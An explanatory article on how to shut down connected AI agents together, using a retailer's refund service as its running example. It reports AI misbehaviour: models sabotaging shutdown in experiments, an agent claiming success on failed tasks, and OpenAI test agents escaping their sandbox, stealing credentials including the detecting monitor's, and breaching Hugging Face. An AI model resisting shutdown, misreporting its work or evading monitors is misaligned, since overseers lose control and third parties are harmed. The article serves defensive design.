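# Coordinated emergency shutdown of connected AI components

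## What it means to shut down many connected AI components together

A coordinated emergency shutdown stops all the connected parts of an AI system together. A central component, the shutdown engine, decides on the shutdown, sends the command and checks the result. Operators resort to it after a security breach, an infrastructure failure or data corruption, when stopping only one part would leave the others acting on bad instructions or half-finished work. Refineries and chemical plants use comparable systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) includes them all in its definition of a kill switch or emergency shutdown system, which lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event.

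The single switch that public debate usually pictures is still more aspiration than reality for AI, according to Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a factory, by contrast, has one big switch for all its machines. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. Unplugging the cable stops the server but does not recall a payment request that the server sent a second earlier, and such requests cause much of the difficulty in stopping a connected system.

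### The parts and how they depend on each other

A component is any part that operators can stop separately, such as a model, a queue, a database, a connection to an outside tool, or an agent. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies in four other countries co-wrote, describes an agentic system as a language model together with tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some agents create sub-agents for particular tasks, so the list of components can change while the system runs.

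The running example is a retailer's refund service. An intake agent opens a case for each customer request. A planner agent decides the case and puts a job on a queue. A refund worker takes jobs from the queue and calls an outside payment provider, which moves the money. An email agent informs the customer. A fraud model scores cases, and an order database holds the records. The worker requests a final check from the fraud model before each payment, and the retailer updates the fraud model using the worker's results, so the two depend on each other. When the alarm comes, 40 jobs are in the queue, 3 payments await a reply from the provider, and refunds are going out at 10 a minute.

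A dependency graph shows which components need answers, data or work from which others. The refund service's graph is small enough to write as a table. The last column gives the result of a partial shutdown, in which one component stops and the rest keep running.

| Component | What it needs | If it alone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Customers' requests | The planner works through the cases already open |
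| Planner agent | Open cases, fraud scores, order records | The worker pays the 40 queued jobs in about four minutes |
| Queue | Jobs from the planner | The planner goes on deciding cases and has nowhere to put the jobs |
| Refund worker | Jobs, the fraud check, the provider's replies | The queue grows, and 3 payments stay unresolved |
| Email agent | Outcomes of cases | Refunds continue and customers hear nothing |
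| Fraud model | The worker's results | The worker waits, or pays without the check, depending on how the retailer built it |
| Order database | Updates from the other components | Agents fail midway or decide from old copies |

The payment provider is missing from the table because the retailer cannot stop it. The retailer can only close its own connection.

An external effect is a change outside the component that caused it, such as a payment, an email or a write to a database. The retailer can reverse some of these effects. If the planner writes a wrong decision into the order database, an engineer can restore the earlier record. *Cordon* (2026), a design for running agents' actions as transactions, separates such local changes from messages and network requests. Releasing these may be irreversible, so a system has to delay them, audit them or offset them afterwards. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan,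 2026) places the moment of no return at the commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke the action on its own. An email passes the commit point when it is handed off for delivery.

A payment can pass that point while the larger task is still open. In the refund service, for example, the provider might pay a customer while the planner is still waiting for a corrected order record. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogues anomalies that often arise because an effect is final, or visible to outsiders, before the workflow that produced it has settled. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), the coordinating program has two tools for dealing with a mistaken payment. One is an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the provider recognise a repeat and pay only once. The other is compensation, a new action that offsets the completed one, such as reclaiming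 the money. Neither erases the original payment, and the customer may already have spent the money.

In-flight work is everything that components have sent but not finished when the shutdown begins. The 40 jobs and the 3 payments both count, but they need different treatment. The jobs are still in the retailer's own queue, so the retailer can hold them back. The retailer has already sent the payments to the provider, which may have paid, declined or never received each one. Less obvious in-flight work includes the tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents that a stop command has to race against, as listed in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents. Work may also continue after a cancel command. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it, according to a comparison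 of agent frameworks in *Airlock* (2026).

The aim of the shutdown is to bring every component to a safe state, in which it causes no further harm. Operators have to define this state for each component in advance, because "off" is not specific enough. For the refund worker, a reasonable definition would be that it holds no job, has recorded each payment it sent as confirmed, declined or unknown, and can no longer send another.

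Switching off one part of a connected system can make another part dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a comparative study of how law handles interruption, recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and opened its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. Shutting down the burning locomotive had seemed the logical response, but the locomotive was helping to hold the rest of the train in place. A dependency graph is meant to show such links before anyone shuts a component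 down.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stopping problems into four types, each with a typical case. The types help to distinguish two demands that are easy to confuse, which are putting the steps of a stop in order and coordinating the stop across several parts.

The escalator is the simple case because the hazard is visible, anyone present may press the button, and stopping generally makes people safer. Even so, an abrupt emergency stop can throw riders off balance, so ordinary stops use a gradual "glide stop".

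A process plant has to be shut down in sequence, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check and an abrupt halt can release them. Engineers design the steps in advance. Sensors, logic and valves automatically bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold, and commonly a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. More generally, a shutdown needs a sequence when a component in the middle of its work holds something that stays under control only while the component keeps running. This is true of the refund worker while a payment is awaiting a reply, because the worker is the part that will receive and record the answer.

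Stopping a train on a shared line also takes coordination, because it changes what the trains behind can safely do, and their drivers have to be warned of a hazard they cannot see. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train to warn its driver. People who raise an alarm also need to see a response. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them so. Seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The queue in the refund service connects the planner and the worker much as a shared line connects trains. Halting the planner does not send the worker a stop signal, and the worker still has four minutes of queued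 jobs to run.

Agentic AI spreads action over models, tools, cloud services and several companies, so a stop may have to be safe, ordered, authenticated and coordinated at once. The system may have several possible stopping points, and halting it at one may leave activity running at another. Tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent also remain after a halt. Perez adds that a capable AI system, unlike a train or reactor, may resist being stopped. Some models in the experiments he reviews sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, though those experiments used contrived dilemmas. In a benchmark of realistic and benign scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the rarer problems, at about 16%.

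The refund service would be hard to stop even if none of its models resisted. Its three unanswered payments pose the same problem as the process plant, and its queue poses the same problem as the railway. Both problems would remain if ordinary software replaced every agent. Resistance mainly affects where the controls should sit, because a control that an agent can alter offers little protection against that agent. It has much less effect on the order of the shutdown steps or on how to handle money already in transit.

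### Immediate and controlled stops

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In Schneider Electric's summary, category 0 is an uncontrolled stop that immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators (the parts that move it). Category 1 is a controlled stop that cuts power only after the actuators have brought the machine to rest. Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. In Universal Robots' version, described in *Stop Categories*, a category 2 stop also keeps the robot arm on its planned path. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable in the event of danger, and category 2 is reserved for changes of operating mode.

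These categories do not rank urgency. An emergency stop is a safety function that one human action sets off, whereas a stop category describes the manner in which the machine comes to rest, and Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls the confusion of the two a common misconception. An emergency can therefore justify either of two procedures:

- An **immediate stop** removes power, access or computing at once, without letting work finish. It corresponds to category 0.
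- A **controlled stop** brings a component to its safe state by planned steps and then removes power or access. It corresponds to category 1.

For software, "power" has to include credentials and network connections, because a worker that loses one server may restart on another. A category 2 stop would pause the worker but leave it with its payment credentials, which is convenient for maintenance but dangerous if those credentials have been stolen.

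In the refund service, stopping the worker immediately prevents any payment it has not yet sent, but leaves 3 payments with no recorded outcome. In a controlled stop, the worker would stop accepting new jobs, wait for the 3 replies, record them and then lose its access. This produces better records but keeps the worker running for as long as the provider takes to reply. The analogy with machinery is also limited here, because a robot arm without power eventually comes to rest, whereas the provider will still complete any valid request it has received after the worker's power is cut.

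Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop device to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". If safety depends on a particular stopping sequence, the machine must have devices that enforce it. Where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. This rule on related equipment closely fits a refund service's planner, queue and worker, although the regulation's clauses do not bind the service because it is not machinery.

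### What each kind of failure takes away

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that different incidents need different kill switches, and a broader intervention causes more collateral disruption. The choice of switch also depends on what still works after the failure, because the people stopping the system have to use some of the same networks, credentials and records that it uses.

A **breach** makes commands and credentials untrustworthy. Agents prove their identity to each other with secret keys or tokens, and an attacker who steals one can act under a trusted name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In one of their scenarios, which is similar to the refund service, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and then reaches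 the agents that handle billing and refunds. After a breach like this, the 40 queued jobs may include forged ones, which weakens the case for letting any of them finish.

If agents can't verify who sent a command, stop commands are as unreliable as payment commands. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also target the shutdown equipment. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

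An **infrastructure failure**, such as the loss of a data centre or a network link, cuts off communication and leaves less time to act. If the shutdown engine sends a command to the refund worker and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the worker has stopped or is running normally behind a broken connection. The 1898 railway rules specified in advance how to treat silence. If no further signal followed the explosion of a detonator, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The Machinery Regulation likewise provides that the loss or return of power or a network connection must not create a hazard, start the machine unexpectedly or prevent a stop already ordered. Time is short because the healthy components keep working, and four minutes without contact is enough for the worker to empty the queue.

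Overload can have a similar effect even when no link is broken. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small coordination flaw makes agents repeatedly replan and hand off tasks until the traffic strains the system. Parts of the system then fail, and other agents accept invented outputs as true.

**Data corruption** means that records and backups can no longer be trusted. Even when the network is sound and every credential is genuine, the planner approves refunds for orders that nobody placed, because the order database lists them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes this as propagation, in which an error or a wrong belief travels along the links between agents. In the refund service, the error also travels in a circle, because the worker pays the bad refunds, the retailer updates the fraud model from the results, and the model's next checks become less reliable.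 A controlled stop can make the damage worse if it overwrites the last good copy of the records with the current ones.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines agents that return to a saved state and finds that restoring an older copy does not undo effects outside the system. In its example, an agent obtains a new cloud credential and fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent requests another, leaving two credentials when the owner knows of only one. Similarly, a backup of the order database from before the alarm would show the 3 refunds as unpaid, and a worker that relied on it could send the money again. Tools for handling this are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

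The three failures can also happen together. An attacker who holds the worker's credentials may also be able to alter the order database, and a storage fault can cut connections as well as damage records. An operator who sees 10 wrong refunds going out every minute often won't know which failures have happened, so they have to choose a first step that is safe under all of them.

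## Deciding that a failure calls for a shutdown

An operator who sees wrong refunds going out has clear evidence of a failure, but the first evidence is usually less direct, such as a login at an odd hour, a server that has stopped responding, or two copies of a record that differ. These also happen on ordinary days, so a shutdown engine that reacts to every one will keep stopping the refund service unnecessarily. But if the engine waits until a failure is certain, the worker will already have processed the whole queue.

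### Signals and how they mislead

The first sign of a breach is often a credential used from an unfamiliar machine, at an unusual rate, or for an operation its owner never performs. In the refund service, only the refund worker's server should present the payment key. An alarm for violations of that rule will also sound when engineers move the worker to a new server, and it will stay silent if a thief sends refunds of ordinary size from the original server.

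Agents' behaviour is the other main source of evidence, but an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It failed 71, claimed success on 64 of those, and never declared a failure. There was no evidence of strategic deception. Their alarm therefore relies on observable signs instead of the agent's verdict. It adds up signs such as long outputs, repeated screens and phrases like "going in circles", and sounds when the total crosses a threshold. It caught 42.3% of the failures, at a median of 31 steps before the end of the run, and sounded on 6.6% of the successful runs. It was weak on fast failures that gave few signs, so it would probably also struggle to catch an agent that hides its misbehaviour.

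A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested six open models and found that the point at which their behaviour drifted too far from its starting pattern varied by a factor of 1.7. The largest model did not drift that far within 500 steps. A retailer that replaces the model behind its planner would have to recalibrate the alarm.

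An infrastructure failure usually shows up as missing heartbeats, the short messages that a component sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. In some designs, components also stop themselves when heartbeats go missing. If the refund worker sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the engine waits for three to go missing, 5 more refunds go out before the alarm. Even then, the worker may only be too busy to send heartbeats. If every component seems to stop in the same second, the most likely cause is a fault in the engine's own connection. Heartbeats can also continue through a real failure, because the code that sends them may keep running while the code that pays refunds is stuck or paying the wrong people.

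Loss of power or network is easier to measure directly, although a network can fail in part, leaving the worker cut off from the engine but still able to reach the payment provider. An outage may also be a symptom of another problem. On 4 July 2026, an internal OpenAI server that supplied software packages to AI agents under test went down because of the agents' own traffic. The responders who restored it found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control.

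For data corruption, the simplest test is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a record and stores with it. If the program computes it again later and gets a different number, something has altered the record. Checksums catch damage from faulty disks and connections, but not a record that was already false when a component stored it, such as an order that nobody placed.

Checking an invariant, a rule that correct records always satisfy, can catch that kind of error. In the refund service, total refunds on an order should never exceed what the customer paid, and every order should match a payment received. A legitimate update may break an invariant for a moment, so a check at the wrong instant raises a false alarm. Comparing copies of a database can also raise false alarms, because one copy often lags behind the other by a few seconds. When two copies differ, the comparison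 doesn't show which is right, and once the system has duplicated a false order everywhere, there is no difference to find.

### Voting among detectors

Engineers reduce these errors by requiring several detectors to agree. Under the two-of-three rule, a system shuts down when any two of its three detectors raise an alarm. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) notes that this rule is common in the process industry.

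Suppose the three detectors err independently, and at each check each one misses a real failure with probability *p* and raises a false alarm with probability *q* when nothing is wrong. The two-of-three rule misses a failure when at least two detectors miss it. The chance that a particular pair misses it while the third detector catches it is *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three miss it is *p*³. The total is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which simplifies to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same reasoning gives 3*q*² − 2*q*³ for a false trip.

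The table uses *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, with one check a minute, or 10,080 checks a week.

| Rule | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false trip | False stops a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | *p* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | 101 |
| Any one of three | *p*³ = 0.001 | 1 − (1 − *q*)³ = 0.029701 | 299 |
| Any two of three | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.028 | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.000298 | 3 |
| All three | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.271 | *q*³ = 0.000001 | 0.01 |

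Two-of-three voting improves on a single detector in both respects, whereas each of the other rules improves one and worsens the other. But at one check a minute, its false-trip chance of 0.000298 still produces three needless shutdowns a week, or about 13 a month. If the refund service has one real failure a month, only about one shutdown in fourteen is justified. Reducing false shutdowns to one a year would require lowering each detector's false-alarm rate from 0.01 to about 0.0008.

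IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for emergency shutdown systems, requires designers to specify a rate of false trips. Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers are often preoccupied with whether a system will act when needed, and that many are unfamiliar with false-trip rates.

The retailer could instead require the vote to hold for two checks in a row. If successive checks were independent, false stops would fall to about one every 21 years, but each shutdown would come a minute later, after 10 more refunds. In practice, false alarms come in runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) examined a monitor for agents that leak data, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% for each action. If the alarms had been independent, about 69% of the agents' episodes would have had at least one. Only 59% did, because the alarms clustered in the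 same episodes. A second alarm a minute after the first is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the checks were independent.

### Shared causes of error

The same problem affects the three detectors. If they all read the order database, one corrupted table can mislead all three. They may also share a network, a clock or an underlying AI model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that failures with a shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy. One method they list, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each device's failures comes from a cause that affects all the devices at once.

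With a share of 10%, the model gives the refund service a 0.001 probability of a shared false alarm at each check, more than three times the 0.000298 from the voting formula. Adding the remaining independent errors raises the number of false stops from 3 to about 12 a week. The one-of-three rule is good at catching failures, but its chance of missing one rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases such shares for industrial equipment on operating experience.

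For AI monitors, 10% may be optimistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same 1,000 items and found that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Running the same monitor repeatedly doesn't solve this either. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its sabotage monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

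If the detectors are as different as possible, with one watching credentials, one watching heartbeats and one checking the order records, their errors will be more independent, but only one of them may detect a stolen key. The other two will then outvote it. Voting makes sense among detectors that look for the same condition in different ways, so the retailer would need one such group for each kind of failure and a rule that any group can trigger a stop. With the original figures, three groups would produce about nine false stops a week.

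### Predicting a violation before it happens

Most of these signals appear only after something has gone wrong. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) aims to raise the alarm earlier. Its typical case is an agent that reads customers' records, saves some of them to a file and emails colleagues a summary that still contains the raw data. A monitor that judges each step separately may approve all three steps.

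SafetyDrift keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to every other in a single step across 285 recorded runs. They treated the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the present one.

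An agent at the mild level, for example, has a 13% chance of reaching a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild, and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation on the following step is 7%. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor keeps separate figures for four kinds of task because their risks differ widely. From the mild level, the five-step risk is 85% in research and communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging it stays below 5% from any level. When the estimated risk crosses a threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent or ask a person.

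On 72 test runs, 38 of which ended in a violation, SafetyDrift detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

The comparison makes SafetyDrift look better than it is, because SafetyDrift has information about the type of task, which nearly determines the outcome. Across all 357 runs, every research and communication run ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run, without monitoring the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The definition of a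 violation is also crude, since the monitor cannot detect whether an agent removed the private data before sending its email. All the runs took place in simulated environments.

The warning time is also short. An agent may take 3.7 steps in well under a minute, which is enough time for a program to block a payment but not for a person to read an alert, find the case and think about it.

### Choosing how much to stop

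Once an alarm seems real, someone has to decide how much to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues, most of them at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggest questions to settle first. Where does the incident originate? Which mechanism or combination of mechanisms will halt it with the least disruption? Who owns that mechanism, and how can others reach the owner? How will anyone verify that it worked?

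Shutdown tools vary widely in how much they can stop. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that blocks a request in a single conversation. The customer's own application must then stop sending further actions. Turning on alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. Axios reports that the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account.

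In the refund service, the narrowest useful stop closes the connection to the payment provider and withdraws the payment key. No more money leaves, but the planner keeps deciding cases and the email agent may announce refunds that nobody will pay. Stopping the planner, queue and worker together prevents that, but a backlog grows. Stopping everything also protects the order database from further writes, which matters if its records are being corrupted.

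The least disruptive stop still has to be sufficient, and how narrow it can be depends on how well the operator can locate the failure. If the evidence points clearly to a stolen payment key, withdrawing the key may be enough. If the order database is corrupt, the planner and updates to the fraud model have to stop too. An operator who doesn't know which failure occurred can reasonably begin by closing the payment connection, because this prevents the most costly effect in all three cases and alters no records. Closing it also cuts off the replies to the 3 outstanding payments, so someone will have to look those payments up later. If wrong decisions keep appearing after the connection closes, the stop was too narrow.

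### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with certain safeguards disabled. The agents left their isolated test environment to look for solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI (2026), in its initial announcement, credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on their own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but it could stop the agents only on its own systems,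 and they were still running at OpenAI.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related activity around the package server. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had detected the agents.

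Nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The intrusion was therefore traced to its source about a day after OpenAI's alert, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended.

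OpenAI had earlier signals. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server outage on 4 July, responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

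OpenAI widened the eventual shutdown in stages. It ended the active runs on 19 July and blocked the test from running at all on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

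OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure that followed. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or unit of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers.

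Under the new 30-minute rule, unresolved doubt leads to a pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight about this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

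### Automatic triggers and human confirmation

Speed is the main argument for automatic triggers. Even if OpenAI meets both of its targets, an hour can pass between detection and a pause. At 10 refunds a minute, the refund service could send 600 refunds in that time.

Human hesitation is another. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area transit station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An engineer looking at an ambiguous alert faces a hazard far less visible than the one those riders saw. OpenAI is building a way to end tests if the people it pages do not respond, and says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools,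 Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company has also told two members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown.

The case for human confirmation rests on the harm done by false stops. Let *P* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm from letting a real failure continue, and *C* the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when *P* × *L* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, 24% of the flagged actions were real leaks, so an automatic stop would be worthwhile only if a needless one did less than about a third of the harm it might prevent. In the voting example, where one stop in fourteen is needed, the limit is a thirteenth.

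*RESCUE* (2026) worked out a similar balance for monitors on AI-controlled robots. With one robot controller, the monitor caught 88% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 7.25%, but acting on its alarms would have done more good than harm only if that rate had been about 1% or less. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have needed a rate of about 3% or less. A monitor can therefore be good at detecting failures and still do more harm than good as an automatic trigger. Automatic stops also create a security risk, because an attacker who learns what sets one off can use it to shut the service down.

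One compromise is to set a strict threshold for automatic action and a looser one for calling a person. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested both on records of a software-writing agent. The strict threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The looser one caught 85.2%, but about one in seven of its alarms was false. An alarm can also bring in a stronger AI model before calling a person. Kumar and colleagues used their alarms this way on 38 runs and rescued 23 of 70 failures.

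For the refund service, what the automatic trigger stops matters more. Closing the payment connection for ten minutes does little harm, because customers can wait ten minutes for a refund, so even a fairly unreliable alarm justifies doing it automatically. Shutting down the whole service is much more disruptive, so a person should decide whether to do it. With payments already on hold, they can make that decision without 10 refunds going out every minute. Fernandez divides authority similarly. The system may recover from a short halt by itself, but if a halt persists, a named person must give a signed decision before work can resume.

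## The shutdown engine and how its command reaches every component

When a detector or a person triggers a shutdown of the refund service, the shutdown engine has to find every running component, stop it and record the result. It may have to do this while the network is failing or an attacker is active inside the system.

### What the engine holds

The engine keeps an inventory of every running component, with its location and last known condition. Keeping the inventory current is hard because agents create sub-agents while they work. Amazon Web Services' guidance *Multi-agent orchestration* describes mature systems in which each software release automatically updates the register of agents. Those updates don't cover sub-agents that the planner creates in the middle of a case. The retailer can address this by issuing credentials only to registered agents, so that an unregistered sub-agent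 has no credentials to act with.

The inventory also has to distinguish components that have stopped from those that have only stopped reporting. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for agents' status reports, marks an agent "offline" when it announces a clean shutdown and "unreachable" when the server has received nothing from it for 2.5 heartbeat intervals. The server may treat an unreachable agent as offline after a longer silence, with 24 hours recommended. A shutdown engine should not make that assumption, because a refund worker that has lost its connection to the engine may still be sending payments.

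Next to the inventory the engine keeps the dependency graph, so that it knows which other components each stop will affect.

The engine also needs the authority to stop each component. In the refund service, it needs permission to end the worker's process, withdraw the payment key and close the connection to the provider. Each of these permissions may be controlled by a different administrator. The engine should be able to withdraw the payment key but not use it, so that an attacker who takes over the engine can halt refunds but not send them.

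Finally, the engine needs a log that survives a crash. Suppose the engine stops the planner, then crashes before it reaches the worker. If it kept its records only in memory, it restarts with no record of the shutdown and may let the worker continue. AWS lists keeping a coordinating system's state in memory as a common mistake, because a failure of that system disrupts every agent at once.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a shutdown begins with a log entry. The entry raises the epoch number, a counter that lets receivers refuse requests carrying an older number, and the system stops issuing permissions under the old one. A coordinator then finalizes the list of what must stop and contacts each item on it, but it cannot declare the shutdown complete by itself. A separate verifier checks the evidence and never counts missing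 evidence as success, even after a deadline has passed.

### Keeping the engine separate

A shutdown engine that shares credentials, network or power with the system it controls can fail with it. In the OpenAI incident, the agents read stored credentials for the security tool that had detected them. If the refund service's engine kept its keys in the same store as the payment key, one theft could expose both.

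The network path matters most under overload, when stop commands have to queue behind the agents' own traffic. Power matters when the components are in different places. If the engine runs in the retailer's main data centre and the worker in another, a power cut at the main centre stops the engine while the worker keeps making payments.

Some hardware now builds in part of this separation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Sentry, a reference design from the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors agents from a separate trust domain, so an attacker who takes over the agents' host machine should not gain control of the monitor. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its permitted boundary.

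### One engine or several

A single shutdown engine is simple to build and avoids conflicting commands, but if it fails, nobody can order a coordinated stop. With several engines, the others can take over if one fails, as long as they have a rule for reaching decisions.

Suppose the retailer runs three engines and requires any two to agree. If one crashes, the other two can still act. If the network splits with two engines on one side and one on the other, the two can still make decisions but can't reach the components on the other side. The third engine can reach those components, but it can't act without a second vote. If the split isolates all three engines from each other, none of them can act.

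A majority vote is enough when engines fail only by crashing. But an engine under an attacker's control can send one vote to one engine and the opposite vote to another. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) guards against this with a stricter rule. Of *n* coordinators (the paper's term for the engines), *n* − ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋ must approve each decision, where the brackets mean rounding down. With four coordinators, that is three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so if only one coordinator is dishonest, at least one shared member is honest. An honest coordinator gives only one final vote on each decision, so the dishonest one can't get two contradictory decisions approved.

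| Coordinators | Votes needed | Crashes the group can survive | Dishonest coordinators that still cannot produce contradictory decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Under this rule, adding a second coordinator makes interruptions more likely. If each coordinator is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a group of two that needs both votes is down about 2% of the time. A group of four that needs three votes is down about 0.06% of the time.

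The danger of a deadlock depends on what the engines must agree on. If they must agree to stop the service, it keeps issuing 10 refunds a minute during a network split, whereas requiring agreement to continue would halt it. Metere requires agreement to continue, so his agents pause when too few coordinators are working. The retailer could also let any one engine order a stop and require agreement only to resume. Engines on both sides of a split could then still stop the service, but a single faulty or captured engine could also shut it down.

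### Sending a command and waiting for a reply

The most direct way to stop a component is to send it a command and wait for an acknowledgement. On a working network this takes well under a second, so the refund worker might not send another payment before it stops.

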